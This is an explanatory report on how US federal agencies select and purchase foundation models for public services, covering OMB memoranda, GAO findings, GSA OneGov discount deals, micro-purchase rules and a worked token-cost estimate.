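# How government agencies choose which foundation model powers a public service

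## What is being chosen, and who makes the choice?

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, on which developers can build many different services. Governments have begun to offer the public services built on these models, such as chatbots that answer questions about benefits, voice systems that take calls, and tools that help determine who is eligible for a payment. Agencies rarely train their own models, so someone has to choose which company's model to use. In the United States, that choice goes through the ordinary federal purchasing process and is also subject to newer rules on AI. The person who makes it may work for a contractor.

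Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The agencies classed 445 as high-impact, the official term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, including a voice bot for its call centres.

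### The layers of a service

In one example from DefenseScoop's *Salesforce previews plans to deliver newly authorized ‘AI agents’ across DOD* (2026), the US Army's Human Resources Command has hired the software company Salesforce to supply AI agents for its conversations with soldiers, civilian staff, spouses and veterans. Salesforce estimates that the command manages more than 55 million of these conversations a month.

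The top layer is the agency's own data and instructions, which includes its files, its policy documents, and the written directions that steer the model's answers. Below that is the application, the software that people use, which here is Salesforce's Agentforce 360. The application runs on a cloud, meaning a company's remote data centres, in this case the GovCloud region of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Underneath, a foundation model generates the text. DefenseScoop's account names the customer, the application and the cloud, but not the model. Salesforce's executives described the platform as model-agnostic, meaning that it works with models from several makers.

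A wrong answer can start in any of these layers. For example, a good model will give wrong answers if the policy document it uses is outdated, and errors can also occur when the document is good but the model gets its meaning wrong.

The layers also have different sellers, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, lists them together on *OneGov IT*, its catalogue page for government-wide discount agreements. The page had 22 offers in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were selling access to their own models, and AWS was selling cloud services. Perplexity was selling a research tool that supports several leading models, so an agency that orders it buys an application without specifying a model.

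### Five routes from the maker to the public

An agency can buy directly from the model's maker. It then chooses the model by choosing the seller, and it can switch when the contract ends, or sooner if the terms allow. GSA wants more deals of this kind because, according to its *Launching the OneGov Strategy, for IT*, the government still largely buys software through resellers, which limits visibility and leaves gaps in accountability.

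Agencies still use the older practice of buying through a reseller or a cloud marketplace. GSA acknowledges that many of the early OneGov offers run through resellers, and Larry Hale, one of the officials in charge, told an industry event that the programme is "not anti-reseller", FedScoop reported. The agency still chooses the model, but a cloud company limits the choice to the models it offers, and switching to any other model requires another purchase.

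The choice moves further from the agency when an integrator, a company that combines other firms' products into a working system, bundles a model into its own software. The Internal Revenue Service has adopted Agentforce, according to CX Today's *IRS Adopts Salesforce’s Agentforce as Staffing Cuts Strain Tax Agency Service Quality*. According to *Supported Models*, part of Salesforce's general developer documentation, the default is a "managed mix" of models, including GPT-4o, that Salesforce has optimised. A customer gets this mix unless it chooses from more than thirty alternatives or connects a model for which it has its own account.

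A big enough customer can get a model maker excluded from a vendor's product. Salesforce executives suggested to reporters that, to win the Pentagon's security approval, the company had to attest that it had disabled Anthropic's models. They also described a toggle that could restore those models if the Pentagon changes its stance. An agency that knows to ask can therefore control which model runs inside another company's product.

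On a shared government platform such as GSA's USAi, federal staff can try models from several vendors. GSA decides which models are available, and the agency can switch between them as it likes.

In the last route, the agency buys nothing and links from its website to a public chatbot, as the federal site realfood.gov did with xAI's Grok. Whoever decides what goes on the page chooses the model. The chatbot's maker controls everything visitors encounter after they follow the link, and the agency can change or remove the link.

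Federal figures show how often contractors help develop AI uses, though they don't sort services by route. Agencies described how they developed more than 1,600 of their 2025 uses. Contractors worked on around 63% of these, alone or with agency staff, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Among fully deployed uses, the share was 72%.

Each intermediary between an agency and a model's developer reduces what the agency can learn about the model. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, acknowledges this in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Vendors close to the original developer generally have more to disclose. What an agency can learn through a third party depends on whether the developer will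 cooperate.

### The AI use case inventory

Each federal agency must compile a yearly list of the ways it uses AI, called an AI use case inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which someone designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out an agency's mission, improve decisions or give the public a particular benefit. One product can therefore appear many times. Agencies list projects in development, pilots, live systems and recently retired systems. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't file inventories, and other agencies leave out national security systems. Agencies may omit from the public version anything the law lets them withhold, but OMB doesn't allow them to withhold information to avoid embarrassment.

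OMB's form for reporting AI uses would be the natural place to look up which model runs a given service, but it has no field for the model's name. It does have fields for the vendor's name, the system's security authorization, and the data used to train or evaluate "the model(s) used". Agencies can file a shorter list for everyday office uses. In *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from OSHRC, the small commission that reviews workplace safety disputes, the entry for AI image editing reads "Microsoft 365 apps".

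Agencies filled in the vendor field for only 115 of the 445 high-impact uses, according to *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, an independent tabulation. Government Executive found a version of Microsoft's Copilot in 102 entries across the whole inventory and Anthropic's Claude in 25. Claude is a family of models, but Copilot is an application whose name doesn't identify the underlying model.

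The totals should also be read with care, because agencies report their own AI use. Government Executive puts growth over 2024 at 105%, from a base of 1,757 uses. Brookings puts it at 69%, which implies a base above 2,100, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a similar growth rate.

### Why a model is an awkward thing to buy

Purchasing rules developed around goods that stay the same after delivery, but hosted models change. In its cloud for US government customers, Microsoft retires a model version 18 months after its commercial launch, and every request to it then returns an error. Customers of Microsoft's OpenAI service can take each new default version automatically, upgrade only when the current version expires, or refuse upgrades, in which case the service stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft promises at least two weeks' notice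 before a new version becomes the default, which is a short time to retest a benefits chatbot. When one customer asked about an upgrade in February 2026, Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, replied that the behaviour was expected.

Salesforce reroutes requests for a retired model to a replacement, which can make it hard to tell which model is in use. One paragraph of its documentation names Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind Agentforce's AWS-hosted option, but a table further down the page lists requests for Claude Sonnet 4 as rerouted to Sonnet 4.6. If both are right, a customer who tested Sonnet 4 is now getting answers from Sonnet 4.6.

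The errors also differ in kind. Brookings points out that administrators can trace the logic step by step when a database query gives an odd result, but when an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or reproduce. A model can also answer a question correctly nineteen times and get it wrong on the twentieth, so checking a list of functions isn't enough. The buyer has to test the system with many realistic questions, estimate how often it fails, and decide what failure rate the public should accept. Often it must do this from the outside. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), tells agencies that lack access to the code, model or data behind a high-impact use to test by other means, such as querying the service and observing the outputs.

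A model's developer can also limit how agencies use it. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the foundation models that produce text, usually publish an acceptable use policy that lists permitted and forbidden uses, and agencies must request it when they invite offers for an LLM. Ordinary software has licence terms too, but they seldom restrict what people write with it. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, Government Executive reported, and the Trump administration then ordered agencies to stop using the company's software.

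### From requirement to launch

The program office, which runs the service, starts a purchase with a requirement, a statement of what the service has to do. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22, describes the next steps. The agency convenes a team with staff from purchasing, IT, security, privacy, law and other fields, and makes an initial judgment on whether the use is likely to be high-impact.

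Market research comes next. Staff find out what is for sale, watch demonstrations, and sometimes publish a request for information, which doesn't commit the agency to buying anything. In its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), the Social Security Administration, which serves 70 million Americans, gave respondents 45 days to send up to six pages of advice on its AI strategy. For infrastructure, it asked for architectural approaches "rather than specific commercial products or vendors".

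A contracting officer, who has legal authority to commit the government to a contract, issues the solicitation, the formal invitation to make offers. It contains the evaluation factors, the criteria by which the agency will judge competing offers. These factors probably matter more to the choice of model than anything else in the file, because evaluators aren't supposed to reward a quality that the solicitation left out. Similarly, OMB says an agency may use the information vendors disclose about their models to evaluate offers if the solicitation includes relevant factors.

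Program staff usually judge the technical side of the offers, and the contracting officer signs the award. But many purchases skip most of this process. An agency can place an order under a standing contract, such as one on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, without running a full competition of its own. The Army's work with Salesforce falls under a framework contract worth up to $5.6 billion over ten years. When an office orders from a framework with a single company, the supplier has already been chosen, and perhaps the default model too.

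Before launch, a senior official must accept the security risk of running the system by signing an authorization to operate. The official reviews the system the agency has bought without comparing it with those the agency turned down. Agencies accept AI-specific risks through a separate process, which OMB wants them to leave to trained officials at the lowest appropriate level.

Each agency must also have a chief AI officer. Under M-25-21, this person advises the agency's head on AI, maintains the inventory, sets up the process for identifying high-impact uses and arranges an independent review before anyone accepts the risks of those uses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds advising on AI investments and spending to these duties, and calls the officers "change agents and AI advocates". OMB's list of their duties doesn't include choosing or approving a particular model. In effect,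 whoever writes the requirement and the evaluation factors makes that choice, unless a vendor has already made it.

### Which rules outrank which

Two acts of Congress, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the later Advancing American AI Act, together require OMB to issue guidance and agencies to keep inventories. An executive order is the president's instruction to the agencies; it can't override a statute, and the next president can revoke it. An OMB memorandum turns laws and orders into tasks with deadlines. In April 2025, the White House announced that OMB had revised its two main AI memoranda, as an executive order had directed.

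The acquisition regulation is harder to rank. It sets purchasing procedures and standard clauses and, unlike a memorandum, has the force of law, but its drafters often work from policy that an order or a memorandum has already set. Amending it requires formal rulemaking. A class deviation, which is an agency's authorised departure from its procurement regulation, is quicker. The contract clause, which is the text the vendor signs, ranks lowest.

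An OMB memorandum is addressed to agencies. OMB notes that M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public, so someone misinformed by a chatbot can't base a legal claim on the memorandum alone. A vendor has no obligations to the government under a memorandum until an agency writes the memorandum's requirements into a contract.

The rules on political bias in LLMs began with the president and reached individual contracts through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the agencies. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing OMB to write guidance, which it issued on December 11 as memorandum M-26-04. From then on, every new solicitation for an LLM had to include contract terms on political bias, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. OMB also advised agencies to mark these terms as material to payment, which helps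 an agency terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

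## What do US federal rules say about choosing between models?

OMB memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, is still the main federal rule on buying AI. OMB's list of memoranda showed no replacement as of late June 2026. Under M-25-22, agencies must test the AI that vendors offer and guard against dependence on one vendor. OMB doesn't explain how to compare two models or which qualities should count most.

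The memorandum applies to any contract that follows a solicitation issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that an agency has renewed or extended since then.

### The steps of a purchase

OMB uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of the requirements include a qualifier such as "to the greatest extent practicable", which leaves the agency to judge how much it can do.

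| Stage | The agency's task | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Bring together staff from different fields | Should |
| Team | Identify risks to following the nine principles for government AI in a 2020 executive order | Must |
| Early classification | Judge whether the use is likely to be high-impact | Must, to the greatest extent practicable |
| Market research | Search widely, including among new vendors | Should |
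| Demonstrations | Watch products work in realistic conditions | Should, where practicable |
| Solicitation | Tell vendors that the use is high-impact | Must, when practicable |
| Solicitation | Ask for protection against lock-in | Should |
| Selection | Test the proposed solutions | Must, to the greatest extent practicable |
| Selection | Look for risks that the team missed earlier | Should |
| Contract | Include terms on data rights, privacy, lock-in and continued testing | Must, where applicable |
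| Contract | Hold new versions to a performance standard | Encouraged |
| Closeout | Settle access to data with the departing vendor | Should |

The duty to test before award affects the choice of model most directly. An agency that receives three offers, each built on a different model, should normally test all three, and OMB suggests considering a test environment on the agency's own network. But OMB doesn't define "practicable", and an agency that skips the tests doesn't have to record why. The summary of the memorandum in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, makes the duty weaker still by listing testing among the things agencies "are encouraged to" do. GAO's wording understates a provision that uses "must", but it suggests how easily a busy contracting office could treat the tests as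 optional.

OMB also strongly encourages agencies to describe the results they want and let bidders decide how to achieve them. For example, an agency could ask for a chatbot that answers a set share of test questions correctly. The agency can then hold the vendor to that target after award. Under this approach, the bidder chooses the model unless the agency says otherwise.

An agency can reconsider its choice later. OMB recommends that agencies periodically check whether the system is still worth its cost, including how well it compares with alternatives, and asks them to decide in advance what would make them stop using it. For updates, OMB says only that agencies should consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI "enhancements, features, or components". It doesn't mention a change of the underlying model, so a vendor could argue that replacing one version with the next is ordinary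 maintenance.

### Test data that the vendor can't see

An agency that runs its own evaluation must use data it has defined itself, such as its own set of questions and correct answers. OMB adds that this data should resemble real use as closely as possible, and that the vendor should have no access to it. A vendor with access could adjust its product to the test questions, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how well the product handles other questions.

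This rule appears among the contract terms for monitoring a system after award, but its wording covers "any independent evaluations", so an agency has good reason to apply it when comparing offers too. An agency may instead let the vendor do the testing, as long as the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify or, if practicable, reproduce.

OMB's current memorandum on buying AI requires contracts to let agencies disclose a vendor's test methods and results "internally", so the public may never see them. The previous memorandum, M-24-18, had a broader rule for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Contracts could not stop agencies from disclosing how they tested a system or what they found, according to the text in AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024), part of an online collection of AI policy documents. The current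 memorandum doesn't forbid publication, but it doesn't protect an agency's freedom to publish when a vendor objects.

### Suggested criteria for judging offers

In a footnote, OMB lists vendor practices that agencies can use as evaluation criteria. These include providing well-defined interfaces for exchanging data with other software, documentation that would help another company take over the work, and open-source licences for models and datasets. Agencies can also consider whether a vendor's pricing is transparent. OMB's examples of transparent pricing include publishing uniform prices, setting no minimum spend, and disclosing which subcontractors the vendor hired and how it chose them.

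These criteria mainly address vendor lock-in, the dependence on one supplier that makes switching costly. They don't measure how well a model answers the public's questions. Suppose two companies bid to supply a benefits chatbot. One offers a closed model that gets 95 of 100 test questions right, and the other offers an openly licensed, well-documented model that gets 80 right. On the footnote's criteria, the second bid looks better. The agency can add accuracy to the criteria, because OMB presents its list only as examples. If the agency doesn't, its evaluators have little basis for preferring the more accurate model.

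Agencies still have good reason to worry about lock-in. A senior GSA official told GAO that today's AI market resembles the search-engine market of the early 2000s, and that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves. An agency that can switch models easily can also recover from a bad first choice, but it needs to measure how well the model answers to know when to switch.

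OMB has since made part of the pricing advice mandatory. Its *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) says that solicitations and contracts issued after March 31, 2026 must require IT vendors to disclose prices and usage to the government. This should help an agency find out what others pay for the same product.

### The policy of buying American AI

M-25-22 also says it is US policy to buy American and to maximise the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States", consistent with applicable law. OMB doesn't define the phrase, and it is hard to apply to AI models. The place of development could be the company's headquarters, the offices where its researchers work, or the data centre where it trained the model. Where a model is "produced" is even harder to determine, since a hosted model generates its answers on whichever servers handle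 the request.

An American company might take a Chinese developer's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, train it further in Virginia and sell the result. A French company might run its own model entirely in American data centres. The memorandum doesn't settle whether either product is American. It also doesn't set a minimum share of American content, require a certificate from the vendor, or specify how much better a foreign product must be for an agency to choose it.

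The policy of favouring American AI makes no difference to many purchases, because GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all come from American companies. It matters more when a foreign model is on offer, and it can then conflict with OMB's own suggestion to reward open licences.

### Purchases that the memorandum doesn't cover

The memorandum doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI for national security systems. It also doesn't cover AI that agencies buy for research, unless the research is meant to produce an application for the agency.

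Two other exclusions matter more for public services. One covers AI that a contractor chooses to use when the contract doesn't call for it. If an agency hires a company to answer letters from the public, and the company's staff draft the replies with a chatbot, the memorandum doesn't govern which chatbot they use. OMB recognises the risk and tells agencies to work out when a solicitation should require vendors to disclose their use of AI, but it doesn't require disclosure in every case.

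The other exclusion comes from the Advancing American AI Act and exempts any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". An agency considers whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. In OMB's example, a word processor in which AI suggests text or corrects spelling and grammar would probably be exempt, but word-processing software that people use primarily for its AI would probably not be.

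The example is out of date because office software now comes with assistants that draft whole documents, summarise long files and answer questions about them. Such software still seems to pass both parts of the test for an exemption, since it is widely available and people still use it to type and format text. Yet the assistant may run on the same model as a chatbot that the agency would have to test before buying. The agency also can't know, when it buys the software, whether staff will use it mainly for its AI.

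How a vendor packages the assistant can also affect whether the federal testing rule applies. If the vendor sells it under a separate licence, the memorandum applies because AI is the main purpose of that purchase. If the vendor includes it in the standard subscription, the agency can plausibly treat it as exempt.

A chatbot that an agency buys to serve the public should be covered by the memorandum, since AI is its main purpose. Coverage is less clear when a chatbot comes as part of another product. GAO reports that GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor added a customer-support chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. If that software is widely sold, the chatbot may well not be covered.

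Such cases could become more common, because the administration wants agencies to buy more commercial products. In *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (2026), OMB asked agencies to report by May 4, 2026 on the number and value of their recent non-commercial contracts. A product whose main purpose is AI isn't exempt just because it is commercial. But ordinary commercial software increasingly includes AI, so as agencies buy more of it, they will acquire more models that they didn't choose.

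### The comparison rule that OMB dropped

*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18), which OMB issued under the Biden administration in September 2024, came closer to explaining how to choose. It required "an objective and empirical basis" for selecting certain generative AI products. Agencies had to take steps to compare the performance, cost, safety, security and trustworthiness of the available products under the conditions in which they expected to use them. They also had to consider a range of alternatives, and could not favour a proprietary product over an open-source one just because it was proprietary.

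OMB also suggested that agencies list the most common kinds of task their staff would use the system for, then assess several products on each kind. Vendors had to supply the results of their own tests and of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. OMB encouraged agencies to ensure that this evidence covered risks such as false content and privacy breaches.

The rule applied to "general use enterprise-wide" generative AI, meaning broad tools for several parts of an agency. It didn't cover a chatbot for one specific service, although OMB strongly encouraged agencies to follow the same practices there where they could. The rule also covered general-purpose generative AI that a vendor added to an existing contract, such as one for an operating system or cloud computing, which would have included many of today's office assistants.

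For most purchases, M-24-18 was due to apply to solicitations from March 23, 2025, but OMB replaced it on April 3. GAO dates its end earlier, to an executive order in January 2025. So there is no track record to show whether agencies would have chosen better models under it, or whether it would have slowed them down as its critics feared.

Other provisions ended with it. Agencies had to ask vendors, as far as practicable, to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours or a timescale that matched their severity. For AI that affected rights or safety, agencies had to consider whether they needed to know which version of any model the product used, as far as the vendor knew. AGORA's text also contains advice to write requirements in "vendor- and model-agnostic ways", so that a project could test and switch models quickly.

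The White House said the revised memoranda would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Greg Barbaccia, speaking for the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI. The new memorandum is stricter in one respect, because agencies must test specialised systems as well as general-purpose tools before awarding a contract. But an agency can meet this duty by testing only the product it buys, without learning whether another model would have done better.

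### What GAO found about how agencies buy AI

GAO's review, published in April 2026, examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and GSA. The 44 contracts and agreements for these acquisitions date from September 2018 to February 2025, so they show how agencies bought AI before M-25-22. GAO also warns against generalising from such a small sample, but it is still the best available evidence of how agencies make these purchases.

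The most relevant case is VA's Automated Decision Support, which helps assess veterans' benefits claims. VA officials told GAO that they had struggled to set effective evaluation factors because they lacked technical expertise. This lack of expertise is a serious problem because the rules leave the criteria to each agency. Officials from all five agencies that GAO interviewed reported limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers.

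Agencies also had trouble buying AI quickly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. To meet its deadlines, it ordered through an existing contract, whose terms didn't let it require the vendor to keep testing the system after the award. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said that a contract under the standard regulation can take two years to award. By then, the models in the original offers may be several generations old.

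Some buyers did gather evidence before committing. Maven, a military programme that analyses imagery to identify possible targets, gave small contracts to several vendors so it could test their products before making larger purchases. GSA repeatedly ran a set of tests on leading models for USAi, its shared platform. Officials said this helped them judge whether new versions were worth their often much higher prices.

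Agencies often didn't record what they learned. VA tried a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, and retired it in January 2023 because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Officials didn't document the lessons, even though VA had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record of the problem, and FEMA continued with that vendor for another 12 months. FEMA has since retired the system.

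None of the four agencies required staff to collect such lessons systematically. GAO recommended that all four start doing so and send the lessons to a shared repository run by GSA, and they agreed. Officials also said they would welcome vetted, reusable contract terms. GSA has since prepared standard AI contract language that takes effect on October 19, 2026, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

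Officials running some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample told GAO that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. This was their judgment rather than a measurement, and the sample included image analysis and other systems very different from a public chatbot. Still, it is a reason to test the whole service as well as the model.

### No minimum score, benchmark or ranking method

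OMB's AI memoranda don't set a minimum score, name a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that every model must take, or prescribe a way to rank competing models. M-25-21 requires testing before launch for high-impact uses but sets no general pass mark. Under M-26-04, the memorandum on political bias, vendors' documentation includes benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Each agency decides what score is good enough.

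Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. That is a reasonable argument against a single federal score, since a model that writes excellent software may be poor at explaining disability rules in plain language. But the rules could still include a method for comparing models. M-24-18 suggested that agencies compare products on their own common tasks, which doesn't require a universal benchmark, and OMB could have kept that suggestion.

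NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests leading models, signed an agreement with GSA in March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). They plan to develop ways of evaluating models in real work on USAi, guidelines for assessing systems before launch, and tools for measuring them afterwards. GSA already promotes USAi as a place where staff can explore models before deciding what to buy, but M-25-22 doesn't require agencies to try a model there first.

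## How does a model reach the federal price list, and how does its price affect the choice?

Because there is no federal score for comparing models, a buyer is likely to start with what is easy to order and what it costs. GSA influences both. It runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can order from directly, and it negotiates the OneGov discounts that agencies claim through the Schedule. In August 2025, GSA announced that it had added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Schedule. By the end of the month, it had arranged for agencies to get each one for a dollar or less.

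### What a listing shows

To sell through the Schedule (the "Federal Supply Schedule" in regulation), a company needs its own contract or a reseller that has one. GSA decides whether the contractor's prices are fair and reasonable and whether the contractor is "responsible", which broadly means that it has the money, record and ability to deliver. GSA's ordering rules, *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule*, don't require agencies to repeat either check when they place an order.

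A company that wants a OneGov deal also fills in a spreadsheet of its products and submits a promotional offer. GSA assesses the price using spending data, past prices and market research.

None of these checks covers the quality of a model's answers. Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, said GSA was focusing on models that prioritize truthfulness, accuracy, transparency and freedom from ideological bias. But the announcement didn't list any test the three products had passed. GSA also invited other approved AI providers to apply, so a listing doesn't mean GSA prefers one model to another.

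A listing isn't a security approval either. When GSA added the three products, AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had been seeking approval from FedRAMP, the US programme that reviews the security of cloud services. In the meantime they were reaching agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. GSA still accepts cloud providers that are only "in the process of obtaining authorization", as its buying page, GSA's *Buy SI*, puts it. (SI stands for "super intelligence", GSA's new label for AI.)

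### Placing an order

The buying page directs agencies to a reseller for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Resellers such as Carahsoft, a large distributor of government IT, may also handle payment terms and security clearances and connect a product to an agency's systems. Agencies can order Perplexity's research tool from GSA Advantage, the Schedule's online shop. An agency can also authorise one of its contractors to order at OneGov prices, so the company that builds a public service may order the model itself.

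How widely the buyer must look depends on the value of the order.

| Value of the order | What the buyer must do |
|---|---|
| Up to the micro-purchase threshold, usually $15,000 | Order from any Schedule contractor that can meet the need |
| Above that, up to the much higher "simplified acquisition threshold" | Look at what at least three contractors offer, or request quotations; if the product isn't clearly defined or has no fixed price, request quotations |
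| Above the simplified acquisition threshold | Request quotations openly, or from enough contractors to expect at least three; state the basis for selection and follow it |

Quotes from three contractors could all be for the same model, since three resellers could each offer ChatGPT. But a separate rule on brand names lets an agency insist on one manufacturer's product only if that product is essential and market research indicates that similar ones won't meet its needs. The agency must document its reasons, so one that asks only for ChatGPT should have a note on file explaining why Claude or Gemini wouldn't do. If resellers compete for the order, the agency doesn't have to publish the note.

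Under the Schedule rules, an agency must choose the best value, keep enough documentation to support its decision, and give a brief explanation to any losing vendor that asks within three days. The rules don't require an evaluation plan or scores, even for large orders.

### From $1 to a discount on tokens

Under the first big OneGov deal for AI, in August 2025, each participating federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. GSA said OpenAI would add 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. Anthropic matched the price days later and extended its offer to Congress and the courts, GSA announced. Google then undercut both at $0.47 per agency, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. Since then, Perplexity has offered its tool for $0.25 and xAI has offered Grok for $0.42, while Microsoft has made Copilot free for the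 first year.

The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were due to end on September 30, 2026. OpenAI was the first to agree a replacement, under which agencies pay for the tokens they use. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. GSA described the deal as a 27-month discount of 50% with no platform fee or minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can use it too. OpenAI is also waiving a $15 monthly licence fee per user, according to Will (2026) in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

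Anthropic first extended its old offer by a month. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reported that on October 27 GSA announced the replacement, a 40% discount on Claude tokens with no minimum purchase. Google has kept its flat fee, so GSA's price list now includes both a flat fee and a discount on tokens.

| Product | First OneGov price | Price in late November 2026 |
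|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude Enterprise | $1 per agency | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 |

GSA credits OneGov with saving about $1.68 billion, of which $1.4 billion comes from AI agreements that expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. GSA did not explain how it calculated these figures when it announced them. The AI savings come to about $400 for each employee with access. If GSA subtracted what agencies paid from the vendors' ordinary prices, the total includes savings on licences that agencies would never have bought at full price. The 3.5 million figure also measures access rather than use. OpenAI counted just over a million users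 across federal, state and local government.

### Can an agency place a $1 order without comparing vendors?

A $1 price also affects the purchasing procedure, because it puts the order far below the micro-purchase threshold. The usual threshold was $10,000 when the first $1 deals began (Federal Register, 2025) and has been $15,000 since October 1, 2025 (the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*).

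The administration has since overhauled the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide purchasing rules, but kept the exemption for small purchases, or micro-purchases. Part 13 of the *FAR Overhaul* refers buyers making them to subpart 12.4. Under that subpart, buyers can skip competitive quotations if they consider the price reasonable, according to DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Defense Department's training school for purchasing staff.

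The detailed steps for ordering from the Schedule moved from the FAR to GSA's own manual in November 2025, as the National Law Review explained. The manual lets a buyer place a micro-purchase with any contractor that can meet the need, and only recommends that agencies try to spread these orders among contractors. Under both sets of rules, a buyer can therefore place a $1 order without seeking quotations from other vendors. The overhauled FAR could still change, because formal rulemaking is under way. Regulators published two sets of proposed rules in June and September 2026, with a final set to follow, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, from the law firm Wiley.

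GSA tells agencies in its FAQ that they must still get quotes when they buy through OneGov, citing the part of the FAR that used to contain the ordering steps. The current manual doesn't support that advice for a $1 order.

GSA announced the ChatGPT deal at $1 per agency, but its OneGov catalogue in May 2026 listed the price as $1 per user. The Claude offer was also $1 per user by the time Anthropic extended it (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). At that price, an agency with 20,000 users would owe $20,000 and would have to consider three contractors.

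The rule on brand names has no minimum order value. Read literally, it requires even a buyer ordering ChatGPT for $1 to show that rival products wouldn't meet the agency's needs. But for a single-source order, the rule refers the buyer to a justification procedure that applies only above the micro-purchase threshold, so it isn't clear what the buyer has to write down.

Agencies also may not split a requirement into smaller purchases to stay below a threshold. An agency that already plans to roll out a product at full price may struggle to defend the $1 order as a separate purchase. It has a better case if it is using the order to try the product out.

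OMB requires agencies to test AI before awarding a contract, but this may not apply to micro-purchases, because its memorandum covers contracts that follow a solicitation and a buyer can make a micro-purchase without one. So an agency can probably give its whole staff a model without considering any others.

The exemption ends when the price goes up. Above the simplified acquisition threshold, an agency can skip competition for a "logical follow-on" to an earlier order, but only if it held a competition for the earlier order. A $1 order placed without quotations wouldn't qualify, so the agency would have to seek quotations or find another exception, such as showing that only one product can do the job. If it awards a contract this size without competition, it must normally publish its justification within 14 days. By then, though, its staff may have used only one model for a year.

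### A worked example of the new bill

Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff who answer letters and calls from the public. Each sends a model 20 queries a day for 250 working days, which makes 50 million queries a year. An average query has 2,000 tokens of input, including the relevant policy text, and 500 tokens of output.

GSA's buying page gives the discounts but no dollar price per token, so this example uses an assumed vendor list price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The year's 100 billion input tokens would cost $200,000 and its 25 billion output tokens $250,000, or $450,000 in total before the discount.

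Now suppose staff give one query in twenty to an AI agent, which reads a whole case file and works through it in many steps. Each of these jobs uses 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. The number of requests stays the same.

| Yearly bill | Flat fee per agency | List price | 40% off | 50% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries only | $1 | $450,000 | $270,000 | $225,000 |
| One query in twenty becomes an agent job | $1 | $1,677,500 | $1,006,500 | $838,750 |

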